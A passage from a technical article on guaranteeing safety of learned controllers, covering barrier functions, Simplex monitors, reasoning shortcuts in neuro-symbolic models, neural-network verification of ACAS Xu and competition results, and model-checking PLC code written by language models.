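When the valve is closed, $m$ is 2.25, which again gives the limit of 147.75 °C. Opening the valve at full speed never lowers $h$, because any rise in temperature reduces the rise still to come by the same amount. That action therefore satisfies the inequality for every value of $\gamma$.

The filter can now choose the permitted action nearest to the proposal. Given a proposed opening $v_0$, it solves

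$$\min_v\,(v - v_0)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(T + 3 - 5v,\; v) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(T,u), \quad |v-u| \le 0.25, \quad 0 \le v \le 1$$

At 147 °C with the valve closed, $h$ is 0.75. If the controller kept the valve closed, $h$ would drop to −2.25. With $\gamma = 0.5$, $h$ must stay at or above 0.375, which requires a valve opening of at least 0.2125. With $\gamma = 1$, $h$ only has to stay at or above zero, and the smallest sufficient opening is 0.175. The shield had to use 0.25 because its model contained only five valve positions. A smaller $\gamma$ makes the filter intervene earlier, but every allowed value of $\gamma$ gives the same guarantee.

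In many continuous systems the effect of the action on $dh/dt$ is linear, so the inequality is a linear limit on the action. With several actuators and one such limit, $a^{\top}v \le b$, the nearest permitted action has an explicit formula, which Min and Azizan trace through earlier work on learned controllers:

$$v = v_0 - \frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert^2}\; r(a^{\top}v_0 - b)$$

The formula leaves a permitted proposal unchanged and moves any other proposal the shortest distance to the boundary. Adding actuator limits turns the task into a small quadratic program (minimising a squared distance under linear constraints), which a computer can solve at every step. The program has no solution if the barrier inequality and the actuator limits conflict, so the proof must show, before the plant runs, that an action satisfying both exists.

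Barrier functions scale to systems with far too many states to solve as a game, but there is no general method for constructing them. A valid function may also define a smaller safe set than solving the game would, which keeps the controller out of states it could safely have used. ISO/IEC describes the sets as typically conservative, because the method does not actively steer a system back towards safer states, and suggests using the barrier as a detector that triggers a switch to a conventional stabilising controller.

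### The Simplex architecture

That arrangement, in which a monitor switches from the learned controller to a verified backup, is called the Simplex architecture. It is unrelated to the simplex method in linear programming. Zheng and colleagues place it at the bottom of their proposed assurance scheme, where it operates at runtime.

A state is recoverable if the backup controller, taking over in that state, keeps the plant within its limits from then on. The monitor lets the learned controller act only if the next state is certain to be recoverable, and otherwise the backup acts. If the learned controller acts, the next state is recoverable because the monitor has checked it. If the backup acts from a recoverable state, the next state is recoverable because the backup can stay in control and keep the plant within its limits. A plant that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in recoverable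 states, and the learned controller needs no verification. The proof relies on the backup, the monitor, the switch and the model of the plant being correct.

The reactor's backup could open the valve at full speed and hold it open. No action cools the reactor faster, so the recoverable states would be exactly the shield's safe set. A slower backup would make fewer states recoverable. If it opened the valve by only 0.125 per step, starting from closed, the temperature would rise another 5.75 °C after the backup took over, so the monitor would have to enforce a limit of 144.25 °C. TR 5469 lists a null action, such as switching the power off, as another possible backup. If a power loss froze the reactor's valve less than 0.6 open, the temperature would keep rising, so this backup would be useful only with a valve that opens by itself when the power fails.

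In return, the engineers have less to compute than for a shield, because they analyse one simple controller instead of searching over every possible action. But the intervention is coarser, since the backup in this example opens the valve fully when a small correction would have been enough.

The proof also depends on what information the monitor receives and how often it checks. A monitor that receives the proposed action can calculate exactly which state the action leads to. One that receives only the present state must allow for the worst case. When the valve is closed, the worst case is that the learned controller keeps it closed and the temperature rises by 3 °C. The monitor must therefore switch at any temperature above 144.75 °C instead of 147.75 °C, or above 138.75 °C if it checks only every third step.

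## Why a proved rule can still fail to prevent harm

The proofs for shields, barrier functions and Simplex monitors assume that the symbols in the rule match the physical facts, that the rule covers the hazards, that the plant model includes everything the plant can do, and that some safe action exists. If one of these assumptions is false, the software can work exactly as proved and someone can still get hurt.

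### When a symbol does not match the fact

In the robot cell, the arm must be at rest ($S$) when a person is in the zone ($P$). Suppose a camera classifier sets $P$ and misses one entry in 1,000. If people enter the cell 20 times a day, the arm keeps moving with someone inside about once every 50 days. Each time, $P$ is false, so the formula holds and the shield does not intervene. The proof does not cover the classifier's miss rate, so engineers have to measure it.

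Tests on labelled images can find ordinary misses like these. A reasoning shortcut is harder to find, because the model satisfies the rules and gives right answers while its internal symbols mean the wrong things. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to how developers train these models. A network called the concept extractor turns an image into symbols, and fixed logic turns the symbols into a decision. Labelling every symbol in every image is expensive, so developers usually label only the right decision for each image.

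Their main example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that mixes up the two still stops at the right moments. The robot cell has the same structure if the arm must stop when a person is in the zone or the guard is open ($G$). Suppose the network reports $P$ when the guard is open and $G$ when a person is present. Suppose the cell also has a setup mode, in which technicians outside the zone adjust the arm with the guard open, so the arm must stop only if a person is in the zone.

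| True situation | Swapped network reports | Production rule: stop if $P$ or $G$ | Setup rule: right decision | Setup rule: actual decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone empty, guard shut | Zone empty, guard shut | Run | Run | Run |
| Zone empty, guard open | Person, guard shut | Stop | Run | Stop |
| Person, guard shut | Zone empty, guard open | Stop | Stop | **Run** |
| Person, guard open | Person, guard open | Stop | Stop | Stop |

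The production decisions are right in every row, so even training data that cover all four situations cannot expose the swap. Under the setup rule, the arm runs with a person in the zone. In the driving example, engineers reuse the network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, and it keeps driving when pedestrians are in the road.

Marconato and colleagues point out that a shortcut does not harm the decisions the model was trained to make. It becomes dangerous when engineers reuse the symbols, for example in a new operating mode or in a formal check of some property of "person in zone". Yet the ability to reuse symbols under new rules is one of the main reasons to use neuro-symbolic design.

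### Counting the shortcuts

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives an exact condition. Let $g$ be the true values of the symbols, $\beta(g)$ the decision that the logic derives from them, and $\alpha$ a function that turns the true values into the values the network reports. The network makes every training decision correctly if and only if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \quad \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}$$

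The number of shortcuts is the number of functions $\alpha$ that satisfy this condition, minus one for the function that leaves every symbol correct. (The count leaves out networks that hedge between several readings.)

Under the production rule, only one combination of symbols leads to "run", so $\alpha$ must leave it unchanged. The other three all lead to "stop", and $\alpha$ can map each of them to any of the three. That makes $3^3 = 27$ functions, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, $M$ combinations with the same decision multiply the number of functions by $M^M$. Safety rules tend to reduce many situations to a few decisions, which makes them prone to shortcuts. A rule that gave a different decision for every combination would have no shortcuts, provided the training data covered every combination.

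Wiring the guard to an ordinary switch removes the swap but leaves three shortcuts. When the guard is open during training, the arm stops whether or not the network detects a person, so training on these decisions does not correct errors in $P$. But in setup mode, the guard is open and safety depends entirely on $P$.

Using two separate networks, one that receives only the zone as input and one that receives only the guard, eliminates the shortcuts if the data include all four combinations of zone and guard states. If the data never include an open guard with an empty zone, one shortcut returns, because the guard network can then output "shut" every time.

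A zero count is useful because, by a theorem from Marconato and colleagues, it means that any model that fits unlimited data perfectly has the right symbols. The theorem assumes that each image determines the true symbols, that the symbols determine the decision, and that the logic's output becomes less certain when the network spreads its probability over symbols that lead to different decisions. Real models make small decision errors, which can correspond to larger errors in the symbols. When one network reads $k$ separate inputs, a related theorem bounds the symbol error by a constant times the $k$-th root of the decision error, under a further condition on the logic. With two inputs, a decision error of 1% is compatible with a symbol error on the order of 10%.

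Engineers can look for shortcuts before training. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) use a logic solver to search for unintended solutions to the rules. In their example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the rules require the first and last to add up to 3 and the middle two to add up to 3. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules, but only one is correct.

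Checking only for swaps is not enough. If three outputs stand for positions on a rotary table and the rules require each to be one place after the one before, swapping any two breaks a rule, but shifting all three by one place does not. The search problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. The search also needs an explicit list of rules and an intended meaning for each output.

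### Experiments and remedies

*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* tested three ways of combining neural networks with logic, including semantic loss. One task was to add two handwritten digits, with training data that covered every pair. Among models that fitted the data almost perfectly, 83% to 100% learned a shortcut, depending on the method. None did when the network processed each digit separately.

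Processing the digits separately was no longer enough when the data contained only 16 of the 100 pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd digits. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100, was between 85 and 99 for the sums but at most 0.3 for the digits.

The task closest to industrial use was driving, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. The method guaranteed that the actions complied with the rules, and it scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. When the researchers added concept labels, the concept score rose to 60.5 and the action score fell to 68.2. Because the same method recognized concepts much better with labels, difficult images explain only part of the original gap between the two scores. These tests show that shortcuts arise readily in training, but none involved industrial equipment, so they do not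 show how common shortcuts are in factories.

Labels are the most direct remedy and usually the most expensive. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut requires labels for every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations. Labels alone can also fail. In the even-and-odd task, they raised the digit score to 21.5 for semantic loss and made no difference to the other two methods. Adding a penalty for relying on too few symbols brought those two methods to 88.0 and 98.6. A further penalty for failing to reconstruct the image raised the 88.0 to 96.2.

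Where the rules already exclude most wrong meanings, a few well-chosen labels can be enough to exclude the rest. In the four-digit example, Takemura and colleagues show that labelling the first output leaves two of the eight assignments, and labelling a second leaves one. Marconato and colleagues describe a 2025 method that compares each input with a few labelled examples of each concept. The method assumes that images of different concepts form separate clusters inside the network, and it did not eliminate shortcuts in the driving task.

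Training on a second task can replace some of the labels. Suppose the robot cell has a lamp that lights when the guard is open and the zone is empty, and the plant has records of when it was lit. Training the network to predict the lamp as well as the stops reduces the 26 shortcuts to three, and $P$ is correct in all three. Similarly, in the digit experiments, the digit score on a small addition task was zero, but it rose to 98 or more when the same network had to predict the product as well as the sum. The choice of second task matters, because predicting which of two digits is larger can leave a shortcut that predicting their product would exclude.

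Other work changes how the logic connects to the network. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encode rules and constraints in a single matrix and find that such design choices strongly affect whether shortcuts appear. Their evidence is experimental, so engineers would still need to check the symbols in each new application.

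If no remedy is practical, the system can at least signal which symbols are ambiguous. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) trains several concept extractors to make the same correct decisions with different symbols, then averages their outputs, so confidence falls where they disagree. On the driving task, the gap between confidence and actual accuracy on concepts fell from 0.84 to 0.58, while the action score fell from 0.72 to 0.70 (on a scale from 0 to 1). A gap of 0.58 is still far too large for confidence to serve as a safety signal. The method also requires training five to ten extractors instead of one.

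A single network that treats its symbols as independent cannot properly represent this kind of uncertainty. If it cannot determine whether a person is present or the guard is open, it may give each a probability of 0.5. Multiplying the probabilities gives a 25% chance that neither is true and the arm is allowed to run. A 2026 method avoids this by filling in the symbols step by step, with later ones depending on earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues report that it matches or improves on the ensemble while training only one model.

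### When the rule itself is wrong

Even if every symbol is accurate, a rule covers only the hazards that someone wrote down. The reactor's rule limits only its temperature. A shield that cools too strongly can slow the reaction while the feed keeps running, so unreacted material builds up. The temperature stays within the limit until the reactor warms again and this material reacts, giving off more heat than the design allows for.

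Rules can also conflict. Suppose one rule requires the cooling valve to be at least half open at 148 °C or above, and another requires it to be shut when coolant pressure is low, to protect the pump. At 149 °C with low pressure, no valve position satisfies both. A solver can find the conflict in advance by searching for a state in which every action breaks some rule, but people have to decide which rule takes priority. A contradiction among the assumptions of a proof is harder to notice, because every conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so a proof checker will report success.

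Mistranslation is another source of error. Take the requirement "open the emergency cooling if either thermometer reads above 140 °C". With $A$ and $B$ for the two high readings and $C$ for open cooling, the right formula is

$$(A \lor B) \rightarrow C$$

where $\lor$ means "or". Suppose an engineer or a language model writes $(A \land B) \rightarrow C$, with "and" instead. The two formulas agree whenever the thermometers agree. They differ when only one reads high, perhaps because the other has failed, which is the reason for having two thermometers.

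Zheng and colleagues want engineers to check every specification that a language model generates for correct syntax, consistent types, satisfiability, traceability to a requirement and agreement with observed behaviour. The wrong formula passes all of these checks on a plant that behaves well. It is weaker than the right formula, so any behaviour that satisfies the right formula also satisfies the wrong one. Engineers can detect the mistake only if they have an example of bad behaviour, such as one high reading with the cooling shut, and someone recognises that the formula should have rejected it.

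A second check based on the same misunderstanding does not help much. In the workpiece handover that Kim and colleagues simulated, for example, the program and the properties contained the same mistake.

### When the plant differs from its model

Chiatti and colleagues observe that verification guarantees for neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions. Shields also depend on simplified assumptions about the plant. In the reactor example, the highest safe temperature with the cooling valve closed was 147.75 °C, assuming an exact thermometer. If the temperature estimate can be 2 °C too low, a reading of 147.75 °C may mean an actual temperature of 149.75 °C. The temperature then peaks at 152 °C, even if the valve opens at full speed and every decision the shield makes is correct for the reading it receives.

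To fix this, the shield must treat every reading as 2 °C higher, which lowers the closed-valve limit to 145.75 °C. It must also store its own prediction. Suppose it reads 142.75 °C with the valve closed, so the true temperature is at most 144.75 °C. If the valve stays closed, the next temperature is at most 147.75 °C, which is still safe. But the next reading could be 2 °C too high, at 149.75 °C, and adding another 2 °C would give an upper bound of 151.75 °C. The shield avoids this false alarm by keeping the lower of the two upper bounds, which is the predicted 147.75 °C.

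This works only if the error never exceeds 2 °C. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 °C, about one reading in 44 is more than 2 °C too low. A thermometer stuck at 120 °C can be wrong by any amount.

Heat release has a sharper effect. The table shows the closed-valve limit when the reaction can add more than the original 3 °C per step, assuming a fully open valve still removes 5 °C.

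| Greatest heat release per step | Limit with an exact thermometer | Limit with an estimate up to 2 °C off |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C | 147.75 °C | 145.75 °C |
| 4 °C | 145.5 °C | 143.5 °C |
| 5 °C | 142.5 °C | 140.5 °C |
| 6 °C | No shield exists | No shield exists |

With a heat release of 6 °C per step, the temperature rises by at least 1 °C in every step even with the valve fully open. Starting from 100 °C, it passes 150 °C in the 51st step. The procedure that builds the shield therefore removes states until none remain. At exactly 5 °C per step, full cooling can still hold the temperature steady. So if engineers estimate the greatest heat release at 5 °C per step and it is really 5.1 °C, the guarantee disappears completely.

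A more precise assumption can restore it. If the extra heat lasts at most three steps and the reactor then has time to recover, it is safe up to 147 °C with its valve fully open. But the proof then depends on a claim about how long such episodes last, which engineers have to justify from the chemistry.

### When no action is safe

An empty safe set may mean only that the model contains too few actions. Suppose the shield can also shut off the reactor's feed, and the heat release is 6 °C in the step when the feed is shut off and halves in each later step. If the valve starts closed and opens at full speed, the temperature rises by 4.75 °C, then by 0.5 °C, and then falls. A shield exists again, with a closed-valve limit of 144.75 °C.

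Sometimes engineers have no such action to add. If cooling and feed shut-off both fail, the choice may be between venting vapour and letting the vessel burst. The rule $T \le 150$ does not rank these outcomes. Someone has to decide in advance which outcome is less harmful and install equipment that can bring it about.

Stopping a machine can cause harm, although many designs treat stopping as an action that is always available. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that physical actions take time and that stopping midway can create new risks. Cutting the power to a vacuum gripper drops the part it is holding, and an arm that stops while pressing someone against a fixture keeps that person trapped. A fallback manoeuvre can also cause harm, as when a Cruise robotaxi pulled over after a collision in San Francisco in 2023 and dragged the injured pedestrian.

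Gill-Lakhowal therefore wants an approved exit for each stage of a task. Standards for packaging machines and batch plants, and the positions valves take when power fails, may already define some of these exits, but engineers need to check that every stage has one. The article also recommends choosing random moments to withdraw the robot's permission to act, comparing its response with the plan, and recording how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator.

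Random tests can miss a short dangerous stage. If stopping is dangerous for only 0.2 s of a 10 s cycle, each test has a 2% chance of hitting that stage, and 100 tests have a 13% chance of missing it. An engineer who knows the task can test that stage directly, so random tests are most useful for finding dangerous stages nobody thought of.

### How far explicit assumptions help

Defenders of formal methods can reply that none of these failures refutes a proof. In each case an assumption was false, and engineers can document, bound and monitor assumptions. Zheng and colleagues develop this reply for the boundary between learned and symbolic components. They propose contracts that specify each symbol's meaning, units, period of validity, uncertainty and supporting evidence. If a component's assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too great, it should report "unknown" or a degraded status instead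 of a confident value.

A contract like this can change the design. Suppose a camera contract for the robot cell promises a person's position to within 0.1 m after at most 0.2 s. With a stopping time of 0.5 s and a top speed of 1.6 m/s, the arm previously had to start stopping when the person was 0.8 m away. Under the contract, it must start when the person appears to be 1.22 m away.

Responding to "unknown" can also cause frequent stops. If the camera takes 10 images a second and 1% of them produce "unknown", an arm that stops each time stops about every 10 s. Waiting for three in a row cuts this to about once in 28 hours, but the extra 0.2 s adds 0.32 m to the distance. The 28-hour figure holds only if the unclear images are independent. Steam or glare usually spoils many in a row, so the arm would stop more often.

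The reply is most convincing for physical quantities that engineers can measure in a second way. Zheng and colleagues cite statistical methods that derive error bounds for particular operating conditions. If the reactor's temperature estimate is accurate to within 0.5 °C when the stirrer runs normally and 2 °C when it slows, the closed-valve limit could be 147.25 °C in normal running and 145.75 °C when the stirrer slows. Such bounds hold only with a stated probability, and only while conditions resemble those in which engineers collected the data.

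Monitoring an assumption also takes time, and the safe set has to allow for this delay. Suppose a shield designed for 3 °C of heat per step holds the reactor at 147.75 °C with the valve closed, and the heat release jumps to 6 °C. The shield starts opening the valve immediately, but the next reading is 152.5 °C. A monitor that compares this reading with the model detects the excess heat, but the temperature is already over the limit.

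The reply is weaker for symbols. A contract can require a low miss rate, and tests can measure it, but a model with a reasoning shortcut may never output "unknown". Marconato and colleagues note that neuro-symbolic models tend to be very confident even about symbols that have the wrong meaning. An independent sensor, such as a light curtain across the zone, would expose the swapped network the first time a person entered with the guard shut.

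Writing down the assumptions helps with a wrong or missing rule only if someone notices the problem. A runtime monitor that uses the mistranslated thermometer formula reports no violation when one thermometer reads high and the cooling stays off. Engineers are more likely to find the mistake if a second team works from the original hazards without seeing the first team's formulas, although both teams can still overlook the same hazard.

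## Computer-checked verification of trained networks and AI-written control code

The proofs for shields and projection layers hold for any set of weights, so they give no information about what a particular network has learned. A neural-network verifier, by contrast, is a program that takes one trained network with fixed weights and tries to prove that the network's output obeys a rule for every input in a stated set. Engineers use similar tools to check control code written by language models.

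### Bounding a network's output

Take the earlier rule that the reactor's cooling valve must be at least a quarter open at 147 °C or above. Suppose training has produced this network of two neurons, where $r(z) = \max(0, z)$:

$$u(T) = r\big(0.25\,(T-144)\big) - r\big(0.25\,(T-148)\big)$$

The valve starts to open at 144 °C and is fully open at 148 °C. The verifier has to prove that $u \ge 0.25$ at every temperature from 147 to 155 °C. It cannot run the network at each one, because there are infinitely many.

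Interval arithmetic replaces each number with a range. Between 147 and 155 °C, the first neuron outputs between 0.75 and 2.75, and the second between 0 and 1.75. The difference is at least 0.75 − 1.75 = −1 and at most 2.75. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the rule. The lower bound combines the first neuron's output at 147 °C with the second's at 155 °C, but the reactor is never at both temperatures at once.

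Splitting the problem into cases removes the looseness. The second neuron outputs zero up to 148 °C and a positive number above it.

- From 147 to 148 °C, $u = 0.25\,(T-144)$, which runs from 0.75 to 1.
- From 148 to 155 °C, $u = 0.25\,(T-144) - 0.25\,(T-148) = 1$.

The valve is always at least 0.75 open, so the rule holds. Once the verifier has fixed which neurons are active, the network is a linear formula, and exact bounds are easy to calculate.

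The verifier could also split the temperature range. Interval arithmetic alone then gives a lower bound of 0.25 from 147 to 150 °C, 0.25 from 150 to 153 °C and 0.5 from 153 to 155 °C, which is enough. With either method, the number of cases can become very large. A network of 300 neurons has up to $2^{300}$ patterns of active and inactive neurons, and cutting each of five inputs into ten pieces makes 100,000 boxes. The general problem is NP-complete, as Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues note in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), so no known method is fast on every network.

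The leading tools split less by enclosing each undecided neuron between straight lines. In the example, the line that joins the two ends of the second neuron's curve gives

$$r\big(0.25\,(T-148)\big) \le 0.21875\,(T-147)$$

Subtracting this from the first neuron's output gives $u \ge 0.03125\,T - 3.84375$. The right-hand side is lowest at 147 °C, where it is 0.75, so this proves the rule without splitting. In larger networks the lines fit less well, and the tool splits only the cases the lines leave undecided.

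A verifier can return a proof, a counterexample or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and as complete if it reports every true property as true. The small network from the discussion of loss penalties had zero penalty at every whole-number temperature but shut the valve at 147.5 °C. A complete verifier would return 147.5 °C as a counterexample, which an engineer could confirm by running the network once.

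### The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks

The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a very large table. A later design used 45 small neural networks to compress the table by a factor of 1,000 (Bak and Tran, 2022, *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*).

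Each network has 300 neurons in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for a weak turn left or right (1.5 degrees per second), a strong turn left or right (3 degrees per second) and "clear of conflict", which means no turn. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It picks one of the 45 networks based on the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

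In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a verifier called Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One property is that the network does not output "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Reluplex extends the simplex method to neural networks, and splits a neuron into its active and inactive cases only when it has to. Some checks took seconds, while others took days or never finished.

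Today's tools are far faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 186 combinations of network and property, each with a 116-second limit. Three tools settled all 186, proving the property in 139 and finding counterexamples in 47.

A network can violate a property without being dangerous. The head-on property fails for three of the 45 networks. These three are used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least 60 seconds from losing vertical separation, so flying straight on may be reasonable. Katz and colleagues had excluded them from the property for that reason.

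A proof can also assure less than it seems to. The head-on property covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 ft, with one aircraft flying at 980 ft/s or more and the other at 960 ft/s or more. They close at 1,940 ft/s or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the aircraft about 22 ft sideways. If they are at the same altitude, they will pass dangerously close or collide even though the network gives the advice the property requires.

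### From single advisories to whole encounters

The ten properties are open-loop, meaning that each concerns a single run of a network. Whether the aircraft collide depends on the closed loop, in which each turn changes the network's next input. Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop under the generous assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, and the aircraft follows every advisory immediately.

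They first rounded the state of the encounter, for example to the nearest 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5 degrees. With rounded inputs, a network behaves like a finite table, and a computer can look up an entry by running the network. They then worked backwards from every collision, which they defined as less than 500 ft of horizontal distance with no vertical separation. For each group of such states, the program calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, kept the earlier states in which the networks would have given the advisory needed to reach the later ones, and repeated the step. If no earlier states remain, that collision cannot happen. If the program gets back to a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, outside the system's range, it has found a complete path to a collision.

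The search had 1,267,200 groups of collision states to check and found a collision within a minute. The original networks, without rounding, produced it too. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of a faster intruder behind it, and the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

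A proof succeeded for only part of the operating range. The program used finer rounding and checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes, with the aircraft's own speed between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s, and found no collision. This proof covers the rounded controller, so an aircraft relying on it would also have to round its inputs in flight. At 964.1 ft/s, just below the proven range, the original networks caused a collision.

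Random simulation would probably have missed that one. Bak and Tran also simulated 150 million random encounters in which the vertical separation was shrinking. About seven ended in a collision, and the aircraft flew no faster than 343 ft/s in any of those.

Airbus and its research partners have proposed a hybrid that uses the networks in regions where a verifier has shown that their advisories agree acceptably with the original table, and uses the table everywhere else. The table therefore acts like the backup controller in a Simplex architecture, except that the switch depends on a proof completed before the flight. If verification failed on 5% of the table, the aircraft would have to store that 5%, and the compression factor would fall from 1,000 to about 20. The proof establishes that the hybrid follows the table, but a separate closed-loop analysis is needed to determine whether the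 table prevents collisions.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers model networks with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. *No Soundness in the Real World* gives the example of $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$. The exact answer is 1, but a computer that uses double precision and rounds down gets 0, because $2^{53} + 1$ needs one digit too many. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer. The same network can therefore give different outputs on two machines that add the same numbers in a different order.

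*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) constructs images that exploit this gap. It also shows that someone who can choose a network's weights or structure can make a widely used verifier give wrong results. Ordinary rounding errors are tiny, so a margin usually absorbs them. For example, the two-neuron controller keeps the valve at least 0.75 open when the rule requires 0.25, so no realistic rounding error would matter. But margins don't protect against weights chosen to magnify the error. For that case, the paper recommends modelling the arithmetic of both the verifier and the deployed network, or using networks whose restricted number formats avoid the problem.

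Rounding also makes it harder to judge the verifiers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both counted as right. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to obey its limits exactly, and they recomputed every output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output missed the required value by at most $10^{-4}$ still scored points, but it no longer counted as evidence against a tool that had proved the property.

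Verifiers can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-place tool and one from the winner, α,β-CROWN. The last-place tool had 955, which its developer blamed on a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network, but there is no such check for an answer of "proved" that comes without a proof. On a set of 200 problems about image transformers, for example, one tool reported 200 proofs and the overall winner reported 123. The designers of that set had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose an unsound verifier. The 77 additional proofs may all be correct, but no one can tell from the scores.

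The organisers plan to eventually require each tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Such proofs would be especially useful for tools like Vibecheck, which came second. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

### What the verifiers can now reach

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the competition's main track. The table gives its results on seven sets.

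| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Safety conditions hold in every state within stated bounds | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Suitable advisory in a stated range of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Image transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after each pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
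| Remaining life of an aircraft component | 60,000 to 262,000 | Prediction is stable, moves in the right direction or stays in an expected range | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Power-grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | Grid limits hold within a tolerance | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small changes to pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 | 0 | 0 |

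A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The tool proved every property of the largest network in the table but left more than a third of the problems undecided for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the kind of calculation inside the network and the size of the input set.

The first row is the most relevant to the reactor. A safety certificate here is a learned version of a barrier function, in which a network marks out a set of safe states. The verifier checks that those states obey the plant's limits and that the controller keeps the plant within the set. That check covers every state within the bounds, but the plants in these problems have only two to six state variables.

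Closed-loop verification is less advanced. Starting from a set of states, a tool calculates every state the plant could reach at each later moment. Each step overestimates the set somewhat, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. If each step made the set 10% too wide, it would be about 117 times its correct width after 50 steps.

Sasaki and colleagues ran four tools on 12 closed-loop problems, including a cruise control, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. The controllers are small (for example, five layers of 20 neurons or two of 256), and the time windows range from 0.4 to 40 seconds. One tool, CORA, proved 14 of 23 variants, refuted seven and left two undecided. Its bounds for the spacecraft grew out of control even though the simulated flights looked stable. It verified a pole-balancing cart only after each of the four ranges of starting values was reduced to 40% of its original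 width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set.

The way a controller is trained can make it much easier to verify. For a robot that has to drive around an obstacle, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

For a controller with a few measured inputs, a proof can cover the network's whole operating range, but any change to the weights, including retraining, invalidates it. For a network that processes camera images, a proof covers much less. In one set of problems, the verifier had to show that an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 such cases, each for one particular view. The robot cell needs a classifier that detects every person who enters, but engineers cannot state that property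 formally because nobody has a formula for "this image contains a person". They can only prove that the classifier's answer stays the same for images close to ones that people have already labelled.

### Checking control code written by a language model

Control programs are easier to specify than image classifiers. A programmable logic controller (PLC) repeats a short cycle, called a scan, in which it reads its inputs, runs the program once and sets its outputs. Many programs work largely with true-or-false values, and the rules they must satisfy refer to the same variables as the code.

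Suppose an engineer asks a language model for the reactor's emergency cooling. $A$ and $B$ again stand for the two high thermometer readings and $C$ for open cooling, and $R$ is the operator's reset button. The rule $\mathbf{G}\,((A \lor B) \rightarrow C)$ has to hold at the end of every scan. The model writes this in Structured Text, one of the standard PLC languages:

```
IF A OR B THEN C := TRUE; END_IF;
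IF R THEN C := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The program compiles and passes the obvious test, in which the reactor overheats, cools down, and then the operator presses reset. But a model checker, a tool that searches all the states a program can reach, finds a scan in which $A$ and $R$ are both true. In that scan, the first line opens the cooling and the second shuts it while the reactor is still hot.

The tool sends this counterexample back to the language model, which changes the second line:

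```
IF R AND NOT (A OR B) THEN C := FALSE; END_IF;
```

The check now succeeds. The three inputs and the stored value of $C$ have 16 possible combinations, and the rule holds after the scan in all of them. Every scan starts from one of these combinations, so the rule holds after every scan, however long the controller runs.

LLM4PLC, from a group at the University of California, Irvine, established this loop of generation, compilation, model checking and repair, and raised the rate of successful generation from 47% to 72%. Agents4PLC (2024) then automated the loop by dividing the work among several language-model agents. The later *SemaPLC* places generation inside an existing engineering project. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (2026) evaluates generated programs scan by scan, which can expose faults that a compiler accepts, like the one in the first draft.

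*Trace2ST* (2026) starts from recordings of a controller's inputs and outputs instead of a written request, and uses a language model and verification to recover the program. This could help a plant that has lost its source code. But the recordings cover only conditions that occurred while they were being made, so if a reactor never overheated during that time, a program with no emergency cooling would still match them.

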